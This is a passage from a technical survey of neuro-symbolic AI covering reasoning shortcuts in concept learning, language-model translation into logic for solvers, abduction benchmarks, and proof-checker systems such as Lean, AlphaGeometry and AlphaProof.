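4. If the network divides its probability between two combinations with different answers, the system is less confident in its answer than it could be by choosing one of them.

If these assumptions hold and the correct relabelling is the only definite one (one that maps each combination to a single combination) that fits the data, any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the true concepts. The fourth assumption holds for DeepProbLog and for some fuzzy logics. Perfect fit is hard to achieve, and the theorem assumes unlimited data.

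DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning have the same number of definite shortcuts, because all three apply the same rules once the network is certain of its concepts. Switching from one to another therefore does not remove any of these shortcuts.

A 2024 theorem by Yang, Wei and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues restate, describes the opposite case. If some answers in the data are compatible with more than one combination of concepts, then some network has zero error on the answers and unlimited error on the concepts. The exclusive-or task meets this condition because each answer is compatible with two combinations. The theorem measures concept error as −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true combination. A network that is certain of the flipped bits gives the true ones a probability of zero, so its error is infinite. The theorem proves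 only that such a network exists, not that training will find it.

This result also assumes that the network can learn any mapping. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth showed in 2023 that a restricted network can do better. Their network reads each of k inputs separately with the same weights. The rules must also give a different answer for each value when all the inputs share that value. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 are all different, but exclusive-or does not. Under these conditions, the concept error is at most roughly the k-th root of the answer error, up to a constant. An error of 1% on sums of two digits would only limit the error on single digits to about 10%, and the limit gets looser as the numbers get longer.

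Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In one of their examples, four network outputs stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The first and last must sum to 3, and so must the middle two. Swapping the members of either pair, or exchanging the pairs, still satisfies the constraints, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments are possible and seven of them are wrong. Two labels, one from each pair, are enough to rule out the wrong assignments. If the first output is labelled 0, the last must be 3, and a label for either middle output determines the other.

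A check that only swaps pairs of concepts can miss symmetries. Suppose each of three outputs must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The orders 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all fit, but swapping any two values in one of them breaks a constraint.

Deciding whether a set of constraints has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is quick to verify once found, but no known method can always show quickly that none exists. Still, the solver that Takemura and colleagues used took only about half a second on the largest of their eight tasks, with the limit of 10,000.

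### Removing shortcuts

People can label the concepts in some training images, which addresses the problem directly but takes time and money. In the worst case, they have to label every combination of concepts. If the labelled images show red lights and pedestrians but never both together, a flexible network can learn those labels and still misread an image that contains both. Large pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts.

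Takemura and colleagues tested how many outputs they had to tie to their correct concepts before no shortcut remained. The digit tasks needed only one or two, but the coloured shapes needed all eight of the network's outputs and BDD-OIA needed all 21. Their main method did not succeed on SDD-OIA within its limit of 100 rounds. That is hard to reconcile with their description of it, because tying all 21 outputs to their correct concepts should leave only the intended assignment.

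**Changed rules.** A new rule can separate two concepts without any labels. For example, engineers could add a rule that red and green lights never appear together. If the network recognises green lights correctly, it can then no longer mistake a pedestrian for a red light when the light is green. But someone has to think of such a rule, and many tasks don't allow one, such as learning digits from addition, where the rules are fixed.

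Training on several tasks at once can exclude a shortcut, because the shortcut has to fit the answers to every task. Suppose that the only sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and that the system also learns whether the first digit is greater than the second. This excludes the earlier shortcut but allows another, in which 4, 5, 3 and 2 become 3, 6, 4 and 1. If the second task is the product instead, the system can still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, since neither sums nor products depend on order. Marconato and colleagues recommend this option and state, incorrectly, that only the correct reading then fits. Training on the sum, the product and the comparison together leaves only the correct reading. Each extra task needs its own answers for the training data.

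Engineers can add a second network that reconstructs the image from the concepts. If the first network gives 2 and 5 the same name, the second lacks the information to draw the right one, so training discourages merging them. It doesn't discourage swapping 0 and 1, because each digit still has its own name. Reconstruction is feasible for single digits but very difficult for street scenes.

Making the network process each object separately reduced the number of shortcuts in the exclusive-or task from 15 to one, and it requires no labels. The method suits digits that come as separate images. In a street scene, another program must first find the objects, and it may make errors.

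Andolfi and Giunchiglia represent each concept by a prototype built from a few labelled examples. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and a concept's prototype is the average of the lists for its labelled examples. The probability that an image shows a concept is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the image's list and the prototype. If the only concepts are "red light" and "pedestrian", and the squared distances to their prototypes are 1 and 3, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

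With one labelled example per concept, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4% to 96% on the even-and-odd digit task, and from 25% to 94% on the coloured shapes. The method relies on images of the same concept forming a distinct cluster, which is easier for digits than for pedestrians. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report improvements on BDD-OIA, but Marconato and colleagues do not list either prototypes or ordinary concept labels as removing all the shortcuts there.

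### Reporting uncertainty instead

When a shortcut cannot be removed, a system can at least give low confidence for the affected concepts. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains an ensemble of five to ten networks to give correct answers while using different concepts. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, but both must recognise green lights to answer correctly. The average of their outputs therefore has low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. Engineers can use these confidence levels to decide which concepts to label first, which takes fewer labels than using a single network's confidence.

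Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf get a similar result from one network by averaging its output over every relabelling that leaves the answers unchanged. They tested this on images of the digits 0 to 5. The known answer grouped 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 and 5, so the training data never distinguished a 3 from a 4. Calibration error is the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

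| Method | Networks | Correct answers | Calibration error on ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 1 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
| BEARS | 5 | 99.7% | 0.102 |
| NeSyDM, a diffusion model, with longer training | 1 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
| Averaging over relabellings | 1 | 99.6% | 0.013 |

The basic network was almost always right about the group and badly overconfident about the digit. Averaging gives 3, 4 and 5 nearly equal probability for any image in their group, which is well calibrated almost by design but doesn't help identify the digit. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf also supplied the groups in advance, so the experiment measures how much knowing the symmetry helps, not whether the method can discover it. Pushing an ensemble too hard to disagree can also reduce accuracy. With a more aggressive setting, BEARS gave the correct answer only 67.8% of the time.

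### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model also predicts concepts and then an answer, but it usually learns the second step from data instead of taking rules from people. That step is simple, often a weighted sum, so that a reader can see which concepts mattered. In the standard version, people label the concepts in the training images, which ties each name to its meaning. "Label-free" versions take concepts from pretrained models of language and images, and Marra and colleagues warn that these versions may inherit the pretrained models' conceptual errors.

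Without concept labels, a model can learn both the wrong concepts and the wrong rules. In an example from Bortolotti and colleagues (2025), a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs: 0, 0 and 1. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, which never appeared in training, it gives −1 instead of 1. In the paper's experiments, common remedies often failed to recover the intended concepts and rules, even in combination.

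Engineers sometimes let a model learn unnamed concepts and name them afterwards by comparing them with labelled examples. Exchanging the names corrects a model that has swapped 0 and 1, but no choice of names will separate two digits that the model treats as one concept.

### Auditing the concepts

A trace can follow the rules correctly and still describe the input falsely. In the driving example, the trace contains "the light is red" when a pedestrian steps out. Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer might prove that the car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true. The proof would be valid, but it would cover no actual pedestrian, because that symbol is never true in this example.

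Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless if people need only accurate answers that obey the rules, on data like the training data. An auditor who relies on the trace, or an engineer who reuses the concepts under new rules, needs separate evidence about the concepts.

The best evidence of what learned symbols mean is a set of images with labelled concepts, including rare combinations, and a table showing which concepts the network confuses. A single summary score may miss symbols that have the wrong meaning. For example, "concept collapse" measures how far a network merges different concepts, so it is zero for a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

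If no labels are available, an auditor can estimate how many shortcuts the task allows. The rsbench software includes a program for this, countrss, which doesn't need a trained network. An auditor can also train several networks from different starting points and compare their concepts. If the networks give the same answers but learn different concepts, the answers don't determine the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same wrong meaning.

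## Can a language model propose the hypotheses and a solver test them?

In the systems described so far, a network learns its concepts from examples and people usually write the rules. A language model can write both the facts and the rules by translating ordinary text into logic, and a solver can then compute what follows. The model can also suggest hypotheses for the solver to test. In both roles, the solver cannot check what the model has written against the original text or the world.

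### From text to logic

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three stages. A language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver computes the answer, and a final step converts that answer back into words. Chains of if-then rules go to Pyke, a program that does forward and backward chaining. Statements about "all" and "some" go to Prover9, a theorem prover. Ordering puzzles go to a constraint solver, and questions from the American law-school admission test go to Z3, a Microsoft solver that also handles numbers. If the solver reports an error, the message goes back to the model, which tries the translation again.

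*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used only Prover9, but asked the model for ten translations of each problem and took the most common answer. SatLM (Ye and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a specification close to the wording of the problem. Logic-LM borrowed SatLM's format for its Z3 problems. In all three systems, the model describes the problem and the solver works out how to solve it.

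Consider a short text: "A patient may take the drug only if their kidneys are healthy. Ana's kidneys are healthy. May Ana take the drug?" A correct translation is:

- Rule: for every x, MayTake(x) → HealthyKidneys(x)
- Fact: HealthyKidneys(ana)
- Question: MayTake(ana)

Prover9 tests a claim by adding its negation to the premises and searching for a contradiction. It finds none whether it assumes that Ana may take the drug or that she may not, so the answer is "uncertain". This is right because the text makes healthy kidneys necessary but doesn't say that they are enough.

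### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Now suppose the model reads "only if" as "if" and reverses the arrow, so that the rule becomes HealthyKidneys(x) → MayTake(x). The solver again assumes that Ana may not take the drug, and this time it needs only two steps:

HealthyKidneys(ana) → MayTake(ana) (rule)
MayTake(ana) and not MayTake(ana) → contradiction

The answer changes to "true". The proof is valid and the trace is faithful, but the text doesn't support the conclusion. Retrying doesn't help, because the formula is grammatical and the solver reports no error. To catch the mistake, a person has to compare one sentence with one formula, which is easier than checking a long argument.

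The reversed arrow has the same effect as affirming the consequent. A sound solver's inferences never contain that fallacy, but a translator can introduce the same error in the premises.

GPT-4 made several kinds of translation error in these experiments. In a case reported by Pan and colleagues, it reversed a constraint by confusing "below" with "above". Olausson and colleagues describe a translation that used a single symbol, NaziGermanPolitician, for a man named Heinrich Schmidt. The solver then could not show that Schmidt was German, because nothing linked that symbol to the symbol "German". In another case, one rule was that people who read books gain knowledge, but the translation left out the obvious fact that Harry, who had read *Walden*, is a person.

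The last two errors lost information, so the solver returned "uncertain" when the right answer was "true". On the expert-written problems that Olausson and colleagues analysed, LINC missed more true or false conclusions than GPT-4's written reasoning did, but its true or false answers were more often right. This is useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. However, a reversed arrow or a confusion of "above" and "below" can still produce a definite wrong answer.

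### How much the solver helped in 2023

Both papers compared their systems with chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table shows results that Pan and colleagues report for GPT-4, before any retries.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Correct when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA: chains of invented rules | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
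| ProofWriter: longer sets of rules | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO: written by experts | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction: ordering puzzles | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT: law-school admission test | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

The average gain over chain of thought is about five percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 18.4% is a relative improvement averaged over three models, two of them weaker than GPT-4.

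The last two columns matter more for an audit. Every PrOntoQA translation ran, yet 17% of the answers were wrong, so a translation that runs is not necessarily correct. On the law-school questions, only about a third of the translations ran. For the rest, Logic-LM fell back on chain of thought, without a solver, so an audit log would have to mark which answers were backed by a proof.

Retrying mainly fixed grammatical errors in the translations. On FOLIO, it raised the share of GPT-4's translations that could be executed from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among the executable ones fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. *LOGIC-LM++* (2024) notes that repeated rounds hardly improved the logical representations, because the remaining errors were in their meaning.

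LINC helped weaker models most. On FOLIO, it raised the accuracy of StarCoder+, a small open model, from 41.8% to 56.0%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 54.9% to 62.6%. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that could be due to chance. Although experts wrote the 204 FOLIO problems, Olausson and colleagues removed 22 of them before testing because they contained errors.

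On ProofWriter, by contrast, GPT-4 reached 98.3% with LINC, 26% higher than with chain of thought, and its accuracy stayed high however many steps a proof needed. Solvers help most with problems like these, which contain many short, artificial sentences that are easy to translate but hard to combine.

The model must also be able to write the formal language. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) found that a version of CodeLlama-13B trained to follow instructions produced readable translations for 71% of ProofWriter problems, while the base version managed fewer than 1%. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models still struggle, and improves their coverage by having them list the predicates (symbols such as HealthyKidneys) before writing the formulas in a separate step.

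### Do newer models still gain?

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o, which is stronger than the original GPT-4 but now also superseded. The model wrote programs in Prolog, a logic language, or in Python with a solver library.

The largest gain was on Zebra puzzles, which give clues about a row of houses and ask, for example, who lives in each house and with which pet. Accuracy rose from 28.2% with chain of thought to 71.7% with a Python solver. A puzzle with six houses and six features has 720⁶ possible arrangements, or about 139 quadrillion. A solver can try a value and backtrack if it leads to a contradiction, whereas He and Wang found that the language model mostly reasoned forward from rule to rule. Even with the solver, only 12.5% of puzzles of that size came out right. Accuracy fell from 71.7% to 38.1% when the prompt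 lacked a worked example that translated a problem sentence by sentence.

On EntailmentBank, which requires a system to connect everyday scientific facts to a conclusion, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with chain of thought but 27.4% with a Prolog solver. The facts leave out background knowledge that readers supply without noticing, and a program fails if one such link is missing. The Prolog condition had no worked example, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. On grade-school arithmetic problems, chain of thought scored 94.6%, and GPT-4o's best solver result without a worked example was 87.7%. When the same kind of problem contained very large numbers, a Prolog solver raised accuracy from 69.1% to 78.0%.

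The choice of logic can matter as much as the choice of model. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compares solvers like Z3 with answer set programming, a logic language whose rules can hold by default and give way to exceptions. This suits it to non-monotonic reasoning, as when the clear scan overturned the diagnosis of pneumonia. On a test of such reasoning, answer set programming scored 92.9% when a conclusion had to hold in every acceptable reading of the rules and 84.3% when one reading was enough. The Z3-style solver scored 35.8% and 35.0%, barely better than guessing among three answers. But it did better than answer set programming on some constraint puzzles when the prompt included no reference guide to either language. A pipeline that always uses the same solver will therefore fail on some kinds of problem, however good its translations are.

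Some newer papers provide little evidence about newer models. *SymbolLKG* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 78.7% over five sets of problems, against 74.5% for Logic-LM, but its figures for Logic-LM and chain of thought are the ones Pan and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023. SymbolLKG scores lower than Logic-LM on FOLIO (71.4% against 78.9%) and higher on the law-school questions (57.9% against 43.0%).

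The clearest evidence that stronger language models make some symbolic help redundant comes from computer programming. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system for proving that programs behave correctly. Fixed symbolic procedures suggest some of the statements that a proof might need, and a language model suggests others. Adding the symbolic suggestions let the system solve 36 more problems with Llama-3.1-8B, 22 more with Qwen2.5-7B and 15 more with GPT-OSS-20B. It solved no more problems with GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, because that model found the same provable statements by itself. The system no longer needed the symbolic suggestions, but it still had to prove the model's own.

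None of these tests compares a leading model of late 2026 with and without a solver. Results up to 2025 suggest that better models need less help with short deductions but still benefit from a solver when the search is large. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) still describes translation as the bottleneck in many such pipelines. Even when a solver doesn't improve accuracy, it is useful to an auditor because it produces a proof that somebody can check.

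### The solver's proof and the model's explanation

Many pipelines discard the solver's proof. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* describes the solver's reasoning in these systems as "deterministic and invisible", since the solver passes on only a truth value. Engineers who want an audit trail have to save the original text, its translation and the proof together. Even that record doesn't show why the model translated a sentence as it did.

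A chain of thought is easier to read, but the answer may not follow from it. When GPT-4 had to decide whether platypuses are reptiles, it wrote that the premises gave no evidence for this and then answered "false" instead of "uncertain". Olausson and colleagues found this mistake often. They also found GPT-4 affirming the consequent, as when it concluded that Mike held the type of visa that requires a work permit because he would need to apply for one. In hard Zebra puzzles, He and Wang frequently saw written deductions that contradicted the clues.

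In one of Olausson and colleagues' comparisons, the language model wrote the logical formulas and then answered the question itself, without a solver. It did no better than when it answered directly. Although the formulas looked like the reasoning behind the answer, they apparently contributed little to it.

A reader can see when an explanation doesn't match the answer, but it is harder to detect an explanation that reads well and leaves out what drove the answer. Experimenters can plant a hint in the question and check whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. They can also alter the written steps, as Lanham and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. Those models often kept the same answer, so the full written argument can't have been necessary to produce it. A solver's proof does depend on its steps, because the proof that Ana may take the drug fails once someone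 corrects the arrow.

A model's written reasoning can still contain signs that its answer is wrong. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to label the steps in models' explanations of their answers. Unresolved contradictions were more common in explanations of wrong answers, from the first steps onward. Within each set of problems, accuracy was also lower when explanations were longer, though harder problems may have caused both. *AbductionBench* treats the explanations only as model output, not as a record of the model's internal computation.

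### Choosing an explanation and proposing one

Besides deduction from a given text, the design requires abduction, which a language model must do well if it is to supply the hypotheses. AbductionBench, published in November 2026, combines 27 existing problem sets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and detective stories. It tested eight language models from four families, the strongest being GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, both since superseded.

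The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* included its own tests of 11 models, from Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, which has also since been superseded. Both papers test the two stages of abduction separately, giving models a list of explanations in some tasks and asking them to write one in others.

| Task | Whose result | Choosing from a list | Proposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART: what happened between two events in a story? | Average in AbductionBench | 84.5% | 38.2% |
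| e-CARE: what caused an everyday event? | Average in AbductionBench | 82.8% | 47.5% |
| DDXPlus: is the right disease in the top three? | GPT-5.4, in the survey | 98.7% | 63.0% |

The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. ART and e-CARE offer two explanations to choose from, so guessing scores 50%. When models proposed their own explanations, a language model judged whether each one matched a reference, so a different but equally good explanation could be marked wrong. Salimi and colleagues checked samples of the AbductionBench judge's decisions by hand but did not measure its error rate. Each result also comes from only 50 problems per set, so a single model's score near 50% has a typical sampling error of about seven percentage points.

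Salimi and colleagues consider the ART and e-CARE comparison in their survey's own tests hard to interpret because the two formats use different measures. They regard DDXPlus as the clearest evidence of a gap. Scoring there depends on whether a diagnosis is on the list, although a language model still had to decide whether two names meant the same disease.

A system can score well at choosing answers without being able to explain anything. AbductionBench also tested Jev, a commercial decision system that returns a choice and probabilities but writes no text. Jev scored 88.0% on e-CARE, matching most of the language models. It did poorly when the evidence was long, scoring 36.0% on True Detective, a set of mystery stories, where the best language model scored 73.3%.

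Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped when it had to reach an explanation by combining premises. On NeuLR, a set of formal problems, Qwen-3.5-4B's score rose from 13.3% to 68.0%. Written reasoning often lowered scores when the model had to come up with an explanation freely, and on one task Gemma-4-E4B's score fell from 40.0% to 2.7%.

Models were worst at revising their answers. In one AbductionBench task, evidence about a cyberattack arrived over four to six turns, and the model named the likely attacker after each. In 78.5% of 400 runs, it named the same attacker every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right last one, and two went from right to wrong. The task was run only once per case, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or at its minimum, so the results may understate what the models can do. An abductive logic program that received the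 same evidence, by contrast, would recompute its explanations at every turn. In tasks where models could request evidence, their questions also became less relevant as the exchange went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share that a judge rated relevant fell from 52% to 25%.

### Is abduction harder for them than deduction?

The survey pooled results from three 2025 studies and found a median accuracy of 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. These medians mix different models, prompts and problems. The abductive problems may have been harder, so the figures are weak evidence that abduction itself caused the lower accuracy.

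Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, compared deduction and abduction more closely by building both kinds of problem from the same sentences. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, all long superseded, on 216 problems of each kind. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 72.2% on deduction and 41.7% on abduction. With eight examples, its deduction score rose to 95.8% and its abduction score fell to 28.7%, while the larger Llama 3 model scored 84.7% on deduction and 75.5% on abduction.

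Much of GPT-4's poor result comes from how the test was scored. In half of the abductive problems the correct answer was "Neither is a good explanation", and without examples GPT-4 never chose it. It got 90 of the other 108 right, or 83%. In the "neither" problems, one of the rejected options always follows deductively from the premises. For instance, if all smiling people had a fun time and these people are smiling, they must have had a fun time. The test counts this as a deduction and not an explanation, but a person might well give it as the reason for the smiles. Abe and colleagues also limited answers to ten tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room for reasoning. GPT-4 failed to distinguish deductions from explanations, but the result doesn't show that it was unable to find explanations.

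*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced Elenchos, a test that avoids disputes about what counts as a good explanation. It sometimes alters the rules of a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a small language for defining and applying functions). A model has to infer from the system's behaviour whether any rules have changed, and if so which ones. Leading models often detected that a system had changed but struggled to identify how. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them. More reasoning time seemed to bring only modest gains, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that finding preliminary.

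### Proposing with a network and checking with logic

These results suggest having a model propose explanations and a symbolic component test them. Proof assistants such as Lean apply the same idea to mathematics, and some clinical systems can reject a model's suggestion using rules.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Logical Hypothesis Generation for Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, trained a network to propose hypotheses using knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. An observation is a set of items, such as the diseases lupus, antiphospholipid syndrome and Sjögren's syndrome. A hypothesis is a logical query, such as "diseases that hydroxychloroquine treats". A program runs the query on the graph and compares the result with the observation. The network, which is not a general-purpose chatbot, receives a reward in training when the result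 matches the observation.

Suppose the query returns four diseases, including the three observed. Gao and colleagues combine three scores:

- **Jaccard** divides the number of shared items by the number in either set: 3/4 = 0.75.
- **Dice** divides twice the number of shared items by the sum of the two set sizes: 6/7 ≈ 0.86.
- **Overlap** divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set: 3/3 = 1.

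The Jaccard score drops sharply after a small mistake, which makes training unstable, so the other two scores soften the drop. Overlap alone would be a poor measure, because a vague query such as "chronic diseases" that returned 300 items, including all three, would also get an overlap of 1. Its Jaccard score would be only 0.01.

Even a small graph of about 25,000 entities allowed about 50 reasonable hypotheses per observation on average, and checking alone doesn't reduce them to one. Because there were so many, Gao and colleagues let the user limit the search to one aspect, such as treatment, or to a certain number of relations.

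The check also depends on the quality of the graph. If the graph lacks the link between hydroxychloroquine and Sjögren's syndrome, a true hypothesis loses points. A hypothesis can also match a set without explaining it. For example, one drug treats three diseases, but that shared fact doesn't cause any of them. The logical definition of abduction has the same problem, as the example of the flagpole's shadow showed.

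*GEAR* (2025) scores hypotheses without a reference answer, so it doesn't penalize equally good explanations that such an answer would leave out. It measures whether each hypothesis accounts for the observations and makes meaningful predictions about new cases, and how varied the set is. AbductionBench points out that this method works only where hypotheses can run as code.

A third design uses abduction to repair a failed proof. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024), a language model judges whether an action is morally wrong and explains why, and a solver tries to prove the judgment from the explanation. If the proof fails, the model suggests the missing premises, and the cycle repeats. This can reveal assumptions that people take for granted, such as that "Harry" refers to a person.

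It can also make an unsupported claim look proven. Given the correct translation of the text about Ana, the solver returns "uncertain". A model that already treats it as true that Ana may take the drug could propose the missing premise "anyone with healthy kidneys may take the drug". The proof then succeeds, and the new premise meets all three conditions for an abductive explanation: together with the text it entails the claim, it contradicts nothing, and no part of it is superfluous. But it is the same false rule that the reversed arrow produced. A log should therefore mark each premise as either translated from the text or supplied by the model, so that readers know which ones still need evidence.

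### When nobody proposes the right explanation

A consistency check can only test the hypotheses it is given. In the DDXPlus test, the three diseases that GPT-5.4 proposed did not include the right one in 37% of cases, and even a perfect solver could not have recovered it. At best, the solver would have rejected all three, and a clinician would have known to look further. But it would have accepted any wrong disease that fit the recorded findings.

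Asking the model for more suggestions may help, but only if they differ from one another, which is why GEAR measures variety. When a knowledge base already lists the possible diseases, the roles can be reversed, with a symbolic program generating every combination that fits and the language model helping to rank them. GPT-5.4 placed the right disease in its top three 98.7% of the time when it was given the candidates. This approach still misses any disease absent from the knowledge base, such as the pulmonary embolism in the earlier example. A language model trained on medical textbooks might well suggest it, so it makes sense to collect candidates from both sources before checking any.

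## What has the pairing of neural networks with proof checkers achieved in mathematics?

A proof checker lets a neural network guess freely, because wrong guesses waste computing time but do not get into the finished proof. Systems that paired a network with symbolic checking were solving school-olympiad geometry problems in January 2024, and by September 2026 AI agents had produced a machine-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem. General-purpose language models also became good at mathematics over the same period, sometimes without a checker, and researchers disagree about what caused the progress.

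### How Lean represents a proof

Leonardo de Moura created the proof assistant Lean in 2013, and the non-profit Lean FRO now develops it. Its users maintain Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Lean, the statement "P and Q" is the type of pairs that contain a proof of P and a proof of Q, and "if A, then B" is the type of functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean only has to confirm that its type matches the statement.

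This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that if P and Q both hold, then so do Q and P. The other two lines are tactics, small programs that build the proof. The first tactic assumes "P and Q", names that assumption h, and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. The second pairs the right half of h, which proves Q, with the left half, which proves P. No goals remain. Lean's kernel, the small trusted program that checks every step, then confirms that the resulting object has the type stated in the first line. If the last line were "exact h", Lean would reject it, because h proves "P and Q" and the goal is "Q and P".

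A user can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so people can plan a long argument before filling in the details.

A neural network can take over the user's part by reading the current assumptions and goals as text and writing a tactic, which Lean runs. The program discards any tactic that fails. After one that works, the network receives the new goals and continues. Other systems write the whole proof at once. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a model that writes several complete proofs of the same statement and is rewarded for each according to whether Lean accepts it, so nobody has to grade them by hand. Suppose two of eight proofs compile, with a success scoring 1 and a failure 0. The average score is 0.25, so training makes the two proofs above it more likely and the six below it less likely.

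### AlphaGeometry: deduce, construct, resume

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, gave Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry a small specialised language and its own deduction engine. The system does not use Lean, which lacked much of the groundwork for stating olympiad geometry. The engine alternates between applying if-then rules about geometry and solving linear equations between angles, ratios and distances until nothing new follows.

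Suppose that the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too:

1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC, but the goal is not among the results.
2. The language model suggests an auxiliary construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes with the new facts that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

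If the engine had still failed, the model would have suggested another point. The engine cannot suggest points itself, because its rules only relate points already in the figure, and there are infinitely many points to choose from.

Few human proofs exist in a suitable format, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. A program drew random figures, the engine deduced what it could about each, and a second procedure traced every conclusion back to the premises it needed. In one example, the proof that HA is perpendicular to BC used two points, D and E, that the statement does not need. The training data treated such points as auxiliary constructions, which the language model learned to produce. The process yielded 100 million distinct theorems, about 9% of them with auxiliary constructions. The language model had 151 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

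The main test had 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. The original comparison credited Wu's method, a purely symbolic technique from the 1970s that turns a figure into polynomial equations, with solving 10. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran the method and solved 15. They also combined it with AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem.

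| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing its own proofs | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| Engine and Wu's method | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |

With the language model, AlphaGeometry solved 11 more problems than its symbolic engine alone, but only four more than the best purely symbolic combination, which included Wu's method. Wu's method is harder to audit, however, because it can establish that a theorem is true without giving a proof that people can follow. A coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for the AlphaGeometry solutions that Trinh and colleagues submitted.

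AlphaGeometry's language could express 75% of the olympiad's geometry problems since 2000, excluding combinatorial ones. It could not state geometric inequalities, and translating a problem into it could drop part of what had to be proved. A 2004 problem asks for a proof that a point P lies between B and C, but AlphaGeometry proved only that P is on the line through them. Its proof did not use one of the premises, so it established a more general theorem than the translated one.

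Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended the language to moving points and linear equations, which raised the share of 2000–2024 IMO geometry problems it could express from 66% to 88%. They also cut the engine's average running time on hard problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds, and ran several searches in parallel that shared the facts they proved. The new system solved 42 of 50 problems, compared with 27 for the original, 16 for the new engine alone and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. Six of the eight unsolved problems involved inequalities or a variable number of points, which the language could not express. The other two needed advanced techniques that the engine lacked.

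People had still translated these problems into the formal language. Gemini, Google's general language model, was able to translate 33 of the 44 problems that the formal language could express.

### AlphaProof: learning from Lean's verdicts

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers the rest of olympiad mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a network with 3 billion parameters that reads a Lean goal and produces two things: a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program uses both to decide where to spend its effort. At each state s it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

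Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1).

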